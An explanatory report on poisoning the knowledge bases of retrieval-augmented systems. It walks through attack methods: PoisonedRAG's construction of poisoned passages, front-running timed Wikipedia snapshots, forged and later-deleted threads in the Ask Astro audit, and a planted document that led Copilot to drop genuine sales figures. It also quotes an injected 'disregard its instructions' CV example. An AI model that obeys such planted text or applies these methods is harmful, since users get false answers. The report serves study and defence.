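# Knowledge base poisoning in retrieval-augmented systems

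## How retrieval-augmented systems answer questions, and what it means to poison one

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages the system fetches at question time, as well as what the model learned in training. The passages come from a knowledge base, the collection of texts the system can fetch from. This may be a company's private index or, for a system that searches the web, the pages its search engine returns. Knowledge base poisoning means placing text in that collection to change the system's answers. If the collection includes wiki pages, product reviews or support tickets, an outsider can attempt this without modifying the model.

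The name and basic design date from 2020, when Lewis, Perez and colleagues joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They called the knowledge in the model's weights its parametric memory and the index its non-parametric memory. Much of the design's appeal was that the index's owner could replace it with a newer one as the world changed, without retraining the model. The same property makes poisoning easy, since new text in the index can change answers right away.

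### One question, followed through the system

The running example in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the question "Who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*?" The correct answer is Greg Wise.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator has to prepare the knowledge base, a process called ingestion. The operator first collects texts and splits them into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut every article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word pieces, which gave them 21 million passages. The splitting matters for attacks because the retriever (the component that searches the knowledge base) scores passages, not whole documents. *Confundo* (2026), a paper on poisoning RAG systems under practical conditions, notes that these systems split each document into chunks of bounded size before indexing it. An attacker's text may therefore be split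 in two, with the persuasive half separated from the half that matches the question.

An encoder, itself a neural network, then turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the text, such that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The system stores these lists in an index that allows fast search. When the question about Willoughby arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of the same length, and the retriever compares that list with the stored ones. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a text $T$ for a question $Q$ as

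$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

where $f_Q$ is the encoder for questions, $f_T$ is the encoder for texts (some retrievers use one network for both), and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how alike two lists are.

A common choice for $\mathrm{Sim}$ is cosine similarity, which treats each list as the coordinates of an arrow from a shared starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The formula multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96; for (3, 4) and (4, −3), it gives 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers rather than two, but the arithmetic is the same. Some systems use the dot product, which skips the division,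 so longer arrows can score higher.

This score doesn't measure whether a text is true. A passage that wrongly names Hugh Grant as Willoughby is about the same film and role as one that names Greg Wise, so its embedding can be just as close to the question's.

The retriever ranks the passages by score and returns the $k$ highest, the "top k". The value of $k$ is usually small; Zou and colleagues use 5 by default. Many deployed systems then add a reranker, a slower model that evaluates the candidates more closely, reorders them and passes on only the best. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, a study of product recommendation, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give their reranker ten candidates and keep the top five.

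Finally, the system puts the surviving passages into the prompt next to the question, and the language model writes an answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the answer as drawing on both the passages and the knowledge stored in the model's parameters, so the passages influence the answer without fully determining it. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, the original system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. That system's language model had only about 400 million parameters, very few by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a present-day model could supply from memory.

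### What counts as poisoning

In the notation of Lu and colleagues, an attacker who targets $M$ questions replaces the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$ with

$$\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \{T_{p_1}, \dots, T_{p_M}\}$$

where each $T_{p_i}$ is a poisoned text for one of the questions. The retriever and the model stay exactly as they were. The attack succeeds on a question when the system's answer adopts the claim that the attacker chose. For the Willoughby question, they sketch a passage which concedes that older cast lists credited Greg Wise, alleges that newly catalogued studio contracts exposed a labelling error, and reports that film archives now credit Hugh Grant. Every sentence in it is an ordinary statement, and nothing in it addresses the model.

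The formula covers only added texts, but an attacker can also poison an existing document by editing it. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on tracing poisoned passages, defines RAG poisoning as injecting or modifying a small number of documents. This wider definition suits wikis better, since most contributions to them are edits to existing pages.

Knowledge base poisoning differs from training data poisoning, though people often confuse the two. In training data poisoning, the attacker slips samples into the data from which a developer trains a model, which alters the model's weights. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, stresses that poisoning a knowledge base requires no access to the weights. An operator who finds the poisoned text can also delete it without retraining anything. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025)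 lists two separate attacker capabilities: "training data control", and "resource control", which is the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in while running. A single wiki edit could still poison both a model and a knowledge base, if one company copies the page into its training data and another indexes it for retrieval.

Indirect prompt injection is harder to distinguish from poisoning. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term for planting instructions in data that an application is likely to retrieve, so that the model follows them. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's CV, which contains a sentence telling the model to disregard its instructions and call this candidate the best fit. A CV that was only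 poisoned might instead claim a degree the candidate never earned. The planted command works only if the model fails to separate data from instructions, whereas the false claim works even on a model that never obeys commands in its data, because the task requires it to use the CV's contents. A filter that looks for instructions would therefore miss the false claim.

Usage in the literature does not respect this distinction:

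- NIST files "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection and cites PoisonedRAG as an example, although the texts in that attack carry false claims and no instructions.
- *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) applies the same phrase to hidden instructions that arrive through a product review or a support ticket.
- *ADMIT* (2025), an attack on fact-checking systems, takes its threat model from earlier work on indirect prompt injection and then forbids its attacker to use malicious instructions.

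*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each attack by the point where the attacker first acts, so text planted before retrieval counts as knowledge poisoning even when it contains instructions. The survey puts 42 of its 64 attack papers under poisoning and only one, by Greshake and colleagues, under the exploitation of retrieved context. This is somewhat odd, because someone has to plant the instructions in that attack before retrieval too. It seems more useful to use "poisoning" for where the text goes and "injection" for what it contains, so that a single planted review can be both.

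Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of making web content more likely to appear in, or serve as a source for, answers written by AI systems. It is the counterpart of search engine optimization. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) summarises earlier findings that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in a generated answer. An attacker can use all of these techniques, and so can a restaurant that rewrites its website to describe its menu clearly. Yin and colleagues divide the field into white-hat rewriting of content and black-hat manipulation through prompt injection. Many practices fall between the two, such as posting a glowing forum comment about an employer without disclosing the connection. Such a comment is objectionable because it is dishonest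 about facts or authorship, which a retriever does not detect.

### The chain every attack has to complete

To change an answer, a poisoned text must first enter the knowledge base. The retriever must then return it among the top k texts for the target question, and the model, given that text, must produce the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues call these last two requirements the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

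A poisoned text can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. As a baseline, Zou and colleagues tried poisoned texts containing only the target question. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned these texts every time because they matched the question exactly. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, was 3% because the texts didn't contain that answer.

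Because a failure at any step ends the attack, the overall rate is a product. Suppose an attacker submits 100 texts, each for a question of its own. Moderation and ingestion let 50 of them into the knowledge base. The retriever returns 30 of those 50 for their questions, and the model repeats the claim in 15 of those 30 cases:

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.15$$

The second and third factors are conditional rates, with 0.6 being a share of the texts that got in and the last 0.5 a share of the texts that the retriever returned. Zhang and colleagues, who study agents that run many web searches to write a report, use a two-factor version. They multiply the chance that poisoned content reaches the agent by the chance that the report mentions the promoted item once it has. This works because no report in their experiments mentioned the item without such exposure. If a model would sometimes give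 the attacker's answer anyway, the product leaves out those cases, and an experimenter needs a run without the attack for comparison.

The product rule explains some of the disagreement between published success rates. For the attack above, a researcher who gives the poisoned text directly to the model would report 0.5. One who places the text in the knowledge base and relies on the retriever to find it would report 0.30, and one who also counts rejected submissions would report 0.15. According to Zhang and colleagues, work on RAG poisoning generally assumes write access, and work on GEO largely assumes retrieval. A high figure from either literature may therefore be correct as a conditional rate but overstate how often an outsider could succeed.

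Yin and colleagues measured how much an evaluation misses when it skips the retrieval step. They applied seven published attacks to product descriptions, rebuilt the index, and checked whether the altered descriptions still ranked in the retriever's top ten. On average, 79.9% of the descriptions that had ranked tenth before the attack stayed in the top ten, as did 88.5% of those that had ranked sixth. Direct commands to override the model's task had the lowest rate, 59.3% from tenth place, because the added text weakened the match with the query. But when descriptions containing these commands reached the reranker, the commands were very effective at moving them up. An attacker therefore cannot tune the factors separately, because wording that works on the model can make the retriever rank the text lower.

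The factors also do not transfer well between experiments, because a retrieval rate depends on which other passages compete for the top k. Lu and colleagues report ASRs of 0.86 to 0.91 on Natural Questions, but their main test indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages, whereas the full collection holds about 2.7 million. They caution against treating the result as retrieval over the complete collection. Multiplying their rate by an admission rate from a community website would produce a number that does not describe any actual system.

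Two attacker capabilities correspond to the first two steps. Contribution access is the ability to get text into the knowledge base and keep it there. Targeting precision is the ability to have that text retrieved only for the intended questions. Both names are descriptive labels that rarely appear in the literature, where papers usually speak of corpus injection or write access, and of retrieval and generation conditions. The nearest equivalent is in Zhang and colleagues, who say an attacker faces the challenges of gaining write access and making sure the content reaches the model.

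Targeting precision is a slightly stricter requirement than the retrieval condition. A text retrieved for every question about films would meet the retrieval condition for the Willoughby question, but it would also turn up in hundreds of unrelated answers, where someone would be more likely to notice it. This report has no separate term for the model's readiness to repeat the claim, which depends partly on the wording the attacker chooses and partly on the model and the other passages in the prompt, which are mostly outside the attacker's control.

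## Contribution access: who can write to what the model reads

The worked example of the product rule treats moderation and ingestion as a single step that lets 50 of the attacker's 100 texts into the knowledge base. In practice, a site must allow the attacker to submit text, the text must survive the site's moderation, and the operator's ingestion process must then pick it up. The attack also depends on whether the indexed copy remains after someone deletes the original, and on how much authority the system gives it compared with, say, the manufacturer's own manual.

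Permission to submit is the easiest of these to observe, but it can be a poor guide to the rest. Suppose anyone can post on a forum, moderators remove planted posts after an hour, and the operator copies the forum once a week. An attacker who doesn't know when the copying happens has a 1 in 168 chance of having a post up at that moment. Under the same rules and moderation, an attacker who knows the schedule can be almost certain of it.

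### Kinds of write access

Zou and colleagues mention three routes into a knowledge base: malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news or attacker-run websites, and an insider with access to a company's private collection. These routes are worth splitting further because they give the attacker quite different powers.

An attacker who adds a whole document, such as a new thread or a support ticket, controls every word of it. In a private index, the document competes for the top k as soon as it is ingested. Retrieval is much less certain on the open web, where, as Zhang and colleagues point out, even a highly relevant page is not guaranteed to appear in search results. An attacker can get around this by adding to an existing page. A comment under an established thread benefits from the thread's place in the search results, and their Reddit experiments rely on this. However, the attacker can't change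 the rest of the thread, and if the system reads only the beginning of a long page, a comment at the bottom may never reach the model.

Editing existing text, as Wikipedia allows, is more powerful because the attacker can remove a correct statement as well as add a false one. In the Willoughby example, an editor could delete Greg Wise from the cast list, leaving nothing on that page to contradict the claim about Hugh Grant. But wikis keep a public history of edits, which makes such changes easy to undo. Someone who controls a crawled website has no moderator to get past and can change its pages at any time. A new site has no reputation, though, so an attacker gains more by taking over an established one.

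Insiders can use the access they already have. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. Their attacker is an employee who saves a false document on a shared drive and shares it with colleagues. In their example, Eve, a saleswoman at a fictional company, writes a sales report falsely claiming that fleece jacket revenue has collapsed, to compete with the genuine report by her manager, Alice. This failed at first because when an executive asked about jacket sales, Copilot presented and linked to both reports, so he would have noticed the contradiction. When the false report also said that it took precedence over other documents, Copilot left out the genuine figures and the attack worked.

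Eve didn't have permission to edit or delete Alice's report, but by writing her own document she got much the same result for anyone who relied on Copilot's answer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" problem, a standard term in computer security for when someone with fewer permissions tricks a trusted program into acting on their behalf. An operator who wants to know who can change the system's answers therefore needs to check more than who can edit the correct document.

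### Split-view poisoning and front-running

Research on the timing problem in the forum example began with training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get malicious examples into a training set, a question that most earlier work on poisoning had skipped. They describe two attacks that both exploit the delay between someone checking a piece of content and a program copying it.

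In split-view poisoning, the content changes after it has been checked. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download the images. If a web domain has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. They bought some expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. From the logs they identified more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for evidence that someone had already used the attack and found none.

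A RAG operator creates the same gap by approving a list of websites once and then crawling them every night. The approval in effect covers the address, whoever controls it later. Carlini and colleagues' remedy for datasets is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and discard any download that doesn't match. This blocks the attack but also discards images that have changed harmlessly. When they tried it on a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Hash checking would suit most knowledge bases even less, since operators recrawl sites to pick up changes.

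Attackers who can't keep control of a page can use front-running. A moderator may revert their edit within minutes, so they make it just before a scheduled copy of the page is taken. The copy keeps the malicious text after the live page is restored.

### Where the 6.5% figure comes from

Carlini and colleagues worked out how well front-running would do against English Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids people to crawl the live site and instead publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which AI developers use for training. Several programs produce each snapshot in parallel, each going through its own block of articles in numerical order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, which runs the site, publishes the starting time, and the pace changes little between snapshots. This makes it possible to predict when the process will reach a given article:

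$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which the process copies article $i$, $t_0$ is the time at which the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous snapshot. Snapshots don't record when each article was copied, so Carlini and colleagues inferred this from which edits the snapshots included. Most of their predictions were within about 30 minutes of the time they later reconstructed, and the reconstruction was uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average.

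They also needed to know how long a malicious edit lasts. Making malicious edits would have been the most accurate test, but they considered this unethical, so they went through 18 months of edit history instead. They identified reversions by the phrases editors commonly use in their comments, and assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the preceding edit.

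An attacker who edits too early risks a reversion before the snapshot, and one who edits too late misses it. The estimate combines the two risks:

$$\mathcal{A}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat{t}_i + a;\ t_i^{\text{high}})\right)\cdot\left(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat{t}_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\right)$$

$D$ is the set of articles, $\hat{t}_i$ is the predicted time for article $i$, and $a$ is an adjustment that moves every edit earlier or later by the same amount. The true copying time lies between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. The term $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that someone reverts the edit before $t_i^{\text{high}}$, and the last bracket is 0 if the edit comes after $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and 1 otherwise.

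Suppose, for example, that the attacker edits an article at 13:30 and the process copied it between 13:40 and 14:30. The edit is early enough and has to survive for at most an hour, so the article adds about 0.32 to the sum. If the range had begun at 13:20, the article would add nothing, even though the edit might have been in time. With the best choice of $a$, the average over all articles is 0.065.

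So 6.5% is a cautious estimate of how often one well-timed edit would end up in the snapshot. Anyone can edit a far larger share of Wikipedia, but Carlini and colleagues expect rate limits and bans to stop an attacker long before they could poison 6.5% of it. They chose $a$ with hindsight, which slightly favours the attacker, but they allowed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could keep trying. When they repeated the analysis on 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because smaller sites have more predictable snapshots. The median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

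All of this concerned snapshots for training data. Zou and colleagues apply the figure to retrieval, as evidence that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. This is reasonable for a knowledge base built from a Wikipedia snapshot, like the one Lewis and colleagues used for the original RAG system. The figure doesn't apply to a system that searches the live web, where attackers have no snapshot to time their edits to and an edit works for roughly as long as it stays up.

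An average over all articles is also an imperfect guide for a RAG attacker. Attacks on training data need a certain fraction of the dataset, often around 0.01%, and it may not matter much which pages supply it. A RAG attacker who wants to change the answer to one question needs one particular page, and the odds there depend on how closely editors watch it. Carlini and colleagues themselves warn that attackers might pick less active articles.

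As a defence, they proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a while and applying any reversions by trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimate that on English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits reverted before release from 50% to 90%. A RAG operator could delay ingestion in the same way, but the knowledge base would then always be a day old.

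### The Ask Astro audit

*Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in July 2024, examined a RAG system that took in community text on a schedule. Ask Astro was an open-source chatbot that answered technical questions about Apache Airflow, a tool for managing data-processing jobs, and about related products from the company Astronomer. Its developers offered it as a reference implementation, an example for others to build on. Trail of Bits chose it partly for this reason, expecting many other systems to follow a similar design. The findings describe the code as it was at the time of the audit.

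Ask Astro collected text from six kinds of sources:

- official documentation for Airflow and several Astronomer tools
- Astronomer's blog
- documentation from two code repositories of OpenLineage, another open-source project
- issues on GitHub for Airflow, which are public bug reports and requests with comments underneath
- Stack Overflow threads with the "airflow" tag
- source code from the Astronomer Registry, to which users submit components for others to reuse

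The last three include text or code from members of the public. When a question came in, a model reworded it in two ways, the Weaviate database found similar documents, a reranker sorted them, and another model removed the irrelevant ones. All of these steps tested relevance rather than accuracy. According to Trail of Bits, the system gave community discussions and user-submitted code as much authority as the official documentation. The one exception was that it skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or below.

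The most serious finding was a form of front-running. An attacker with several fake accounts could stage a complete discussion on a community forum shortly before an ingestion run and delete the thread once the run was over. The discussion would stay in the index because Ask Astro didn't check whether its sources still existed. Attackers who edit Wikipedia race against moderators who will undo their edits, but here the attackers delete the thread themselves, and moderators may never learn that it existed. Anyone investigating a strange answer later would have to search the database by hand.

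The auditors also found two bugs in the handling of GitHub issues. Ask Astro stored each issue as a single piece of text, with a fixed layout for the title, date, author and comments. A commenter who imitated this layout could make one comment look like a separate issue with invented participants. On GitHub, it would look like a strange comment from an unknown account, but in the text given to the model, it could pass for a discussion among Astronomer's own staff. Developers often try to protect such systems by giving more weight to statements from the vendor's accounts, but this fails if the attacker can forge the account names.

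The other bug was in the code that removed boilerplate from the issues. It deleted everything between the first appearance of one stock phrase and the last appearance of another, so in threads containing the boilerplate, a commenter could hide all the preceding comments by repeating the closing phrase. GitHub only lets strangers add to a discussion, but these bugs gave them something closer to the power to edit the ingested copy.

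Trail of Bits classed the forged threads as split-view poisoning. This stretches the term a little, because the attack doesn't require content to change after someone approves it, but people and the model do end up with different views of the same page. The auditors rated the problem low severity, presumably because the planted text stays in public view, where someone might notice it.

The remaining two findings had little to do with planting text. A flaw in the software that connected Ask Astro to Weaviate could have let a user read private documents if an operator kept them in the same database. A user could also have made the rewording step produce huge amounts of output and run up costs, but not give false answers.

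| Finding | Severity | Fix reported in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted threads stay in the index | High | None |
| Forged or hidden comments in GitHub issues | Low | Yes, in Ask Astro |
| Access to private documents through Weaviate's client software | Medium | Yes, in the client software |
| Excessive output from the rewording step | Low | None |

The high-severity finding is one of the two without a reported fix. Trail of Bits attributed it mainly to Ask Astro's role as an example, and found it understandable that such a project would lack the moderation processes most organisations need in production. This is fair to the developers, but anyone who copied the design had to notice that moderation was missing and add it themselves.

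The auditors mainly recommended that operators have tools to inspect and clean the index. When a moderator deletes an untrusted page, an automated process should promptly delete the indexed copy, and other changes to sources should carry over too. They stressed that this is not enough, because forum moderators have their own aims and aren't responsible for the accuracy of someone else's chatbot. People working for the operator should also review the index continually and record what they remove. The auditors also advised testing each text-processing step with simulated attacks and checking every connection between components for ways to abuse it.

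Citing undecidability results from computer science, they argued that no algorithm can flawlessly tell whether a post is misleading, and that any sufficiently useful RAG system will end up indexing some malicious or misleading content. This doesn't rule out an automatic filter that catches most poisoning attempts.

### What remains after deletion

Even after an operator deletes a poisoned text, its effects may persist for a while. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that a deleted document could still alter Copilot's answers, which they attribute to caching (storing recent results for faster reuse).

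*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a study of knowledge bases that take in new text continuously, tested ways to withdraw poisoned items after an alert: withdrawing everything from the same source, everything from the same batch, or only the exact item. Each method removed all of the poison, but collateral removal, the loss of text that wasn't poisoned, was about 83% by source, 43% by batch, and zero for the exact item. In a system like Ask Astro, withdrawal by source could mean losing all of Stack Overflow because of one thread. To be more selective, an operator needs good records of where each passage came from and some evidence about which one is bad.

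The same experiments found a delay in hiding items on Milvus Lite, a small vector database. When the operator hid an item by changing a setting inside the index, roughly 29–48% of searches immediately afterwards still returned it. No searches returned it when the system filtered the results after each search instead.

*Ghost Echoes* (2026) describes how a deleted record can still affect searches in some vector databases. These databases link each passage to its neighbours and search by following the links. Inserting a record changes the links around it, and deleting the record doesn't necessarily restore them. Later searches may therefore return a somewhat different set of other passages than if the record had never been added, and adding new records can make this worse. This is probably of little use to an attacker with a specific claim to spread, since the claim no longer reaches the model.

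Copies outside the index are a bigger problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with persistent memory, notes that removing a document from an index leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries. If an agent has already written a fake thread's conclusion into its notes, deleting the thread from the index won't change the notes.

### Authority and the content-injection barrier

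Ask Astro gave all its sources equal standing, and anyone could confirm this by reading the code. Commercial systems that search the web are closed, so outsiders have to infer from the answers which sources they favour. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) does this by classifying the publishers that such systems cite. It defines the content-injection barrier as the difficulty of publishing content with a particular publisher's authority. Getting a sentence onto a government website is much harder than posting on a social network, which needs only an account.

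The researchers asked twenty questions about the positions of each of nine Japanese and five US political parties, such as whether the party prioritises restraining government debt or investing in growth. In September 2025, they put each question five times to each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search switched on, and collected 4,200 answers. They counted a citation as a primary source if it led to that party's own website. For other citations, two AI models categorised the publisher based on the web address and the domain's registration record, and the researchers decided when the models disagreed.

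The category then determined the barrier, which counted as low for platforms and personally owned sites, medium for media and other companies, and high for academic and government sites. Rival parties' websites formed a separate group.

| System | Primary, Japan | Primary, US | Low-barrier, Japan | Low-barrier, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 43.9% | 7.2% | at most 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 27.0% | 19.9% | 30.9% |
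| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.9% | 28.1% | at most 19.8% | at most 39.6% |

The "at most" entries are what remains after subtracting the other shares that Mochizuki and colleagues state in their text, so the true values may be much lower. They say in their summary that low-barrier sources make up about 30% of citations, which matches Gemini's US figure, but GPT-5's share was at most about a quarter of that. The systems differ too much for a single "AI search" figure to be very informative.

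All three systems took about 60% of their citations from the parties' own websites in Japan, but well under half in the US. Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that answers about US politics have a wider attack surface. However, this depends on what the systems cite instead. GPT-5 mostly cited high- and medium-barrier sites that are hard for an outsider to alter, including a university archive of presidential documents.

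They also measured how closely the answers reflected each cited page, using the highest cosine similarity between the embeddings of any sentence in the answer and any sentence on the page. Primary and high-barrier sources were more common among citations scoring above 0.9, while low- and medium-barrier sources were more common among those below 0.8. So the systems often cited low-barrier sources but reflected them poorly in their answers.

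This is mildly reassuring, since a model can cite a page without adopting its claims. But it's weak evidence about poisoning, because none of the pages were known to be malicious and the score measures similarity of wording. Party websites and government documents are written in much the same register as the answers, but forum posts aren't, so a model could adopt a forum post's claim in different words and still score below 0.8. Mochizuki and colleagues also say that low-barrier sources still influence the answers.

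The classification is also coarse, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts a preprint the same as a peer-reviewed paper. A reader's comment beneath a newspaper article would presumably count as medium-barrier, because the web address belongs to the newspaper. The paper is also inconsistent about Reddit. It gives Reddit as an example of a low-barrier source, but its instructions to the classifying models list Reddit under media. If the models followed those instructions and nobody corrected the result, the low-barrier shares are too low.

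### Honest mistakes, selective reviews and jokes

The discussion so far covers what contributors can do, whatever their intent. A contribution counts as poisoning only if the contributor means to change the system's answers, and some cases don't fit this definition easily.

An engineer might mistakenly write in her company's wiki that a setting is safe to switch off. If she meant to inform her colleagues, this isn't poisoning, although the company's chatbot may repeat the mistake just as it would repeat a lie. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) do call this kind of harm poisoning in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, where they measured it using 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been reversed. When given the outdated document, Llama abandoned 30% of the answers it had got right without it, and Qwen abandoned 37%. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark of how knowledge bases decay, similarly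 uses "relevance poisoning" for the clutter that builds up when people add documents without tidying them.

The paper defines poisoning by its effect, which makes sense for someone repairing a knowledge base. But a good reason to keep purpose in the definition is that an attacker chooses the question, the page and the moment, and tries something else when a defence works. Outdated documents don't do this, so a defence that handles them well might do badly against an attacker.

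The definition is too broad in another way, because it counts some honest mistakes as attacks. Suppose the engineer notices that the chatbot gives bad advice and edits the wiki to correct it. She has placed text in the knowledge base to change what the system answers, and if she is mistaken, the answer gets worse. But she isn't an attacker, because she doesn't intend to deceive anyone about the facts, who wrote the text or why it is there. The definition seems to need intent to deceive as a further condition.

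With that condition added, a company's review of its own headphones could be either poisoning or ordinary advertising. Suppose the review praises the battery life and leaves out that the headphones tend to overheat. It is poisoning if the company posts it under an invented customer's name, because that deceives readers about who wrote it, and advertising if the company uses its own name. Every sentence is true either way, so checking the facts wouldn't distinguish the two cases. That would require a reliable record of who wrote each review.

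Whether a joke counts as poisoning depends on why it was posted. Zhang and colleagues mention the best-known example, in which Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. That wasn't poisoning, because the joke's author couldn't have meant to influence a system that didn't exist yet. It would be poisoning if someone reposted the joke today to get an AI system to present it as cooking advice. An operator who found the passage in the index usually couldn't tell which had happened, and would have to remove it in either case.

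## Targeting precision: getting a text retrieved for chosen questions

A text in the knowledge base can affect an answer only if the retriever returns it. A small example with two-number embeddings shows how an attacker can get a text retrieved for one question without affecting another.

Suppose the target question has the embedding $q = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the knowledge base holds three legitimate passages, $D_1 = (0.96, 0.28)$, $D_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $D_3 = (0, 1)$. These vectors all have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the dot product. The retriever returns the best two passages ($k = 2$). The attacker adds a text $P = (0.76, 0.65)$, whose length is also 1 after rounding. The attacker doesn't care about a second question, $r = (0, 1)$.

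| Passage | Score for $q$ | Score for $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | 0.936 | 0.28 |
| $D_2$ | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| $D_3$ | 0.6 | 1 |
| $P$ (poisoned) | 0.998 | 0.65 |

Before the attack, the retriever returns $D_2$ and $D_1$ for $q$. Afterwards it returns $P$ and $D_2$, so $P$ has taken first place and displaced $D_1$, a legitimate passage. For $r$, $P$ ranks third, so the model never receives it. $P$'s rank depends on the other passages as well as on $P$ itself. If the operator deleted $D_2$, $P$ would move up to second place for $r$ even though its text hadn't changed.

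The encoder computes the numbers 0.76 and 0.65 from the text, so the attacker can't enter them into the index directly. The attacker has to find words whose embedding is near $q$ and which also lead the model to produce the answer the attacker wants.

### Two conditions from one optimisation problem

Zou and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks $M$ target questions $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ and a wrong answer $R_i$ for each, then looks for the set of poisoned texts $\Gamma$ that achieves

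$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma) = \mathrm{RETRIEVE}(Q_i, f_Q, f_T, \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of $k$ texts that the retriever returns from the poisoned knowledge base, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the model answers $R_i$ and 0 otherwise. The attacker therefore tries to maximise the ASR.

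Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't read the knowledge base or query the system's language model, and so can't calculate this quantity, let alone maximise it. They instead require each poisoned text $P$ to meet the simpler retrieval and generation conditions.

The retrieval condition comes from the constraint. Poisoned texts can reach the model only through $\mathcal{E}$, so a text outside the top $k$ has no effect, and $P$ must be in $\mathcal{E}(Q; \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$. The generation condition comes from the objective, since the model has to answer $R$ given whatever is in $\mathcal{E}$. Because the attacker doesn't know which other texts will be there, Zou and colleagues require the model to answer $R$ when $P$ is the only text in its context, on the theory that this also makes $R$ more likely when other texts are present.

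Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary, but only the first strictly is. The second is more of a rule of thumb, because a model that gives the attacker's answer when $P$ is its only context may change that answer when an honest passage contradicts $P$. In their tests on Natural Questions with five retrieved texts, the model gave the attacker's answer 48% of the time when one text was poisoned, 84% when three were, and 100% when all five were. Their standard attack plants five texts per question against a retriever that returns five, so it usually fills the whole top $k$. Attacks that plant a single document, covered in the next section, don't have this advantage.

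The two conditions can also conflict. A copy of the question is the closest match but gives the model no answer to repeat. A persuasive passage for a false answer will include much that the question doesn't mention, which can move the passage's embedding away from the question's.

Zou and colleagues handle this by building each poisoned text from two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means joining them end to end. They write $I$ first, to meet the generation condition. GPT-4 drafts a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and the attacker checks whether a model that sees only this passage gives that answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 writes another, up to 50 drafts. On every dataset, the average number needed was below three.

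The attacker then adds $S$ to meet the retrieval condition. Without access to the retriever, $S$ is just the target question, copied word for word. With access, the attacker can solve

$$S = \arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\ f_T(S' \oplus I)\big)$$

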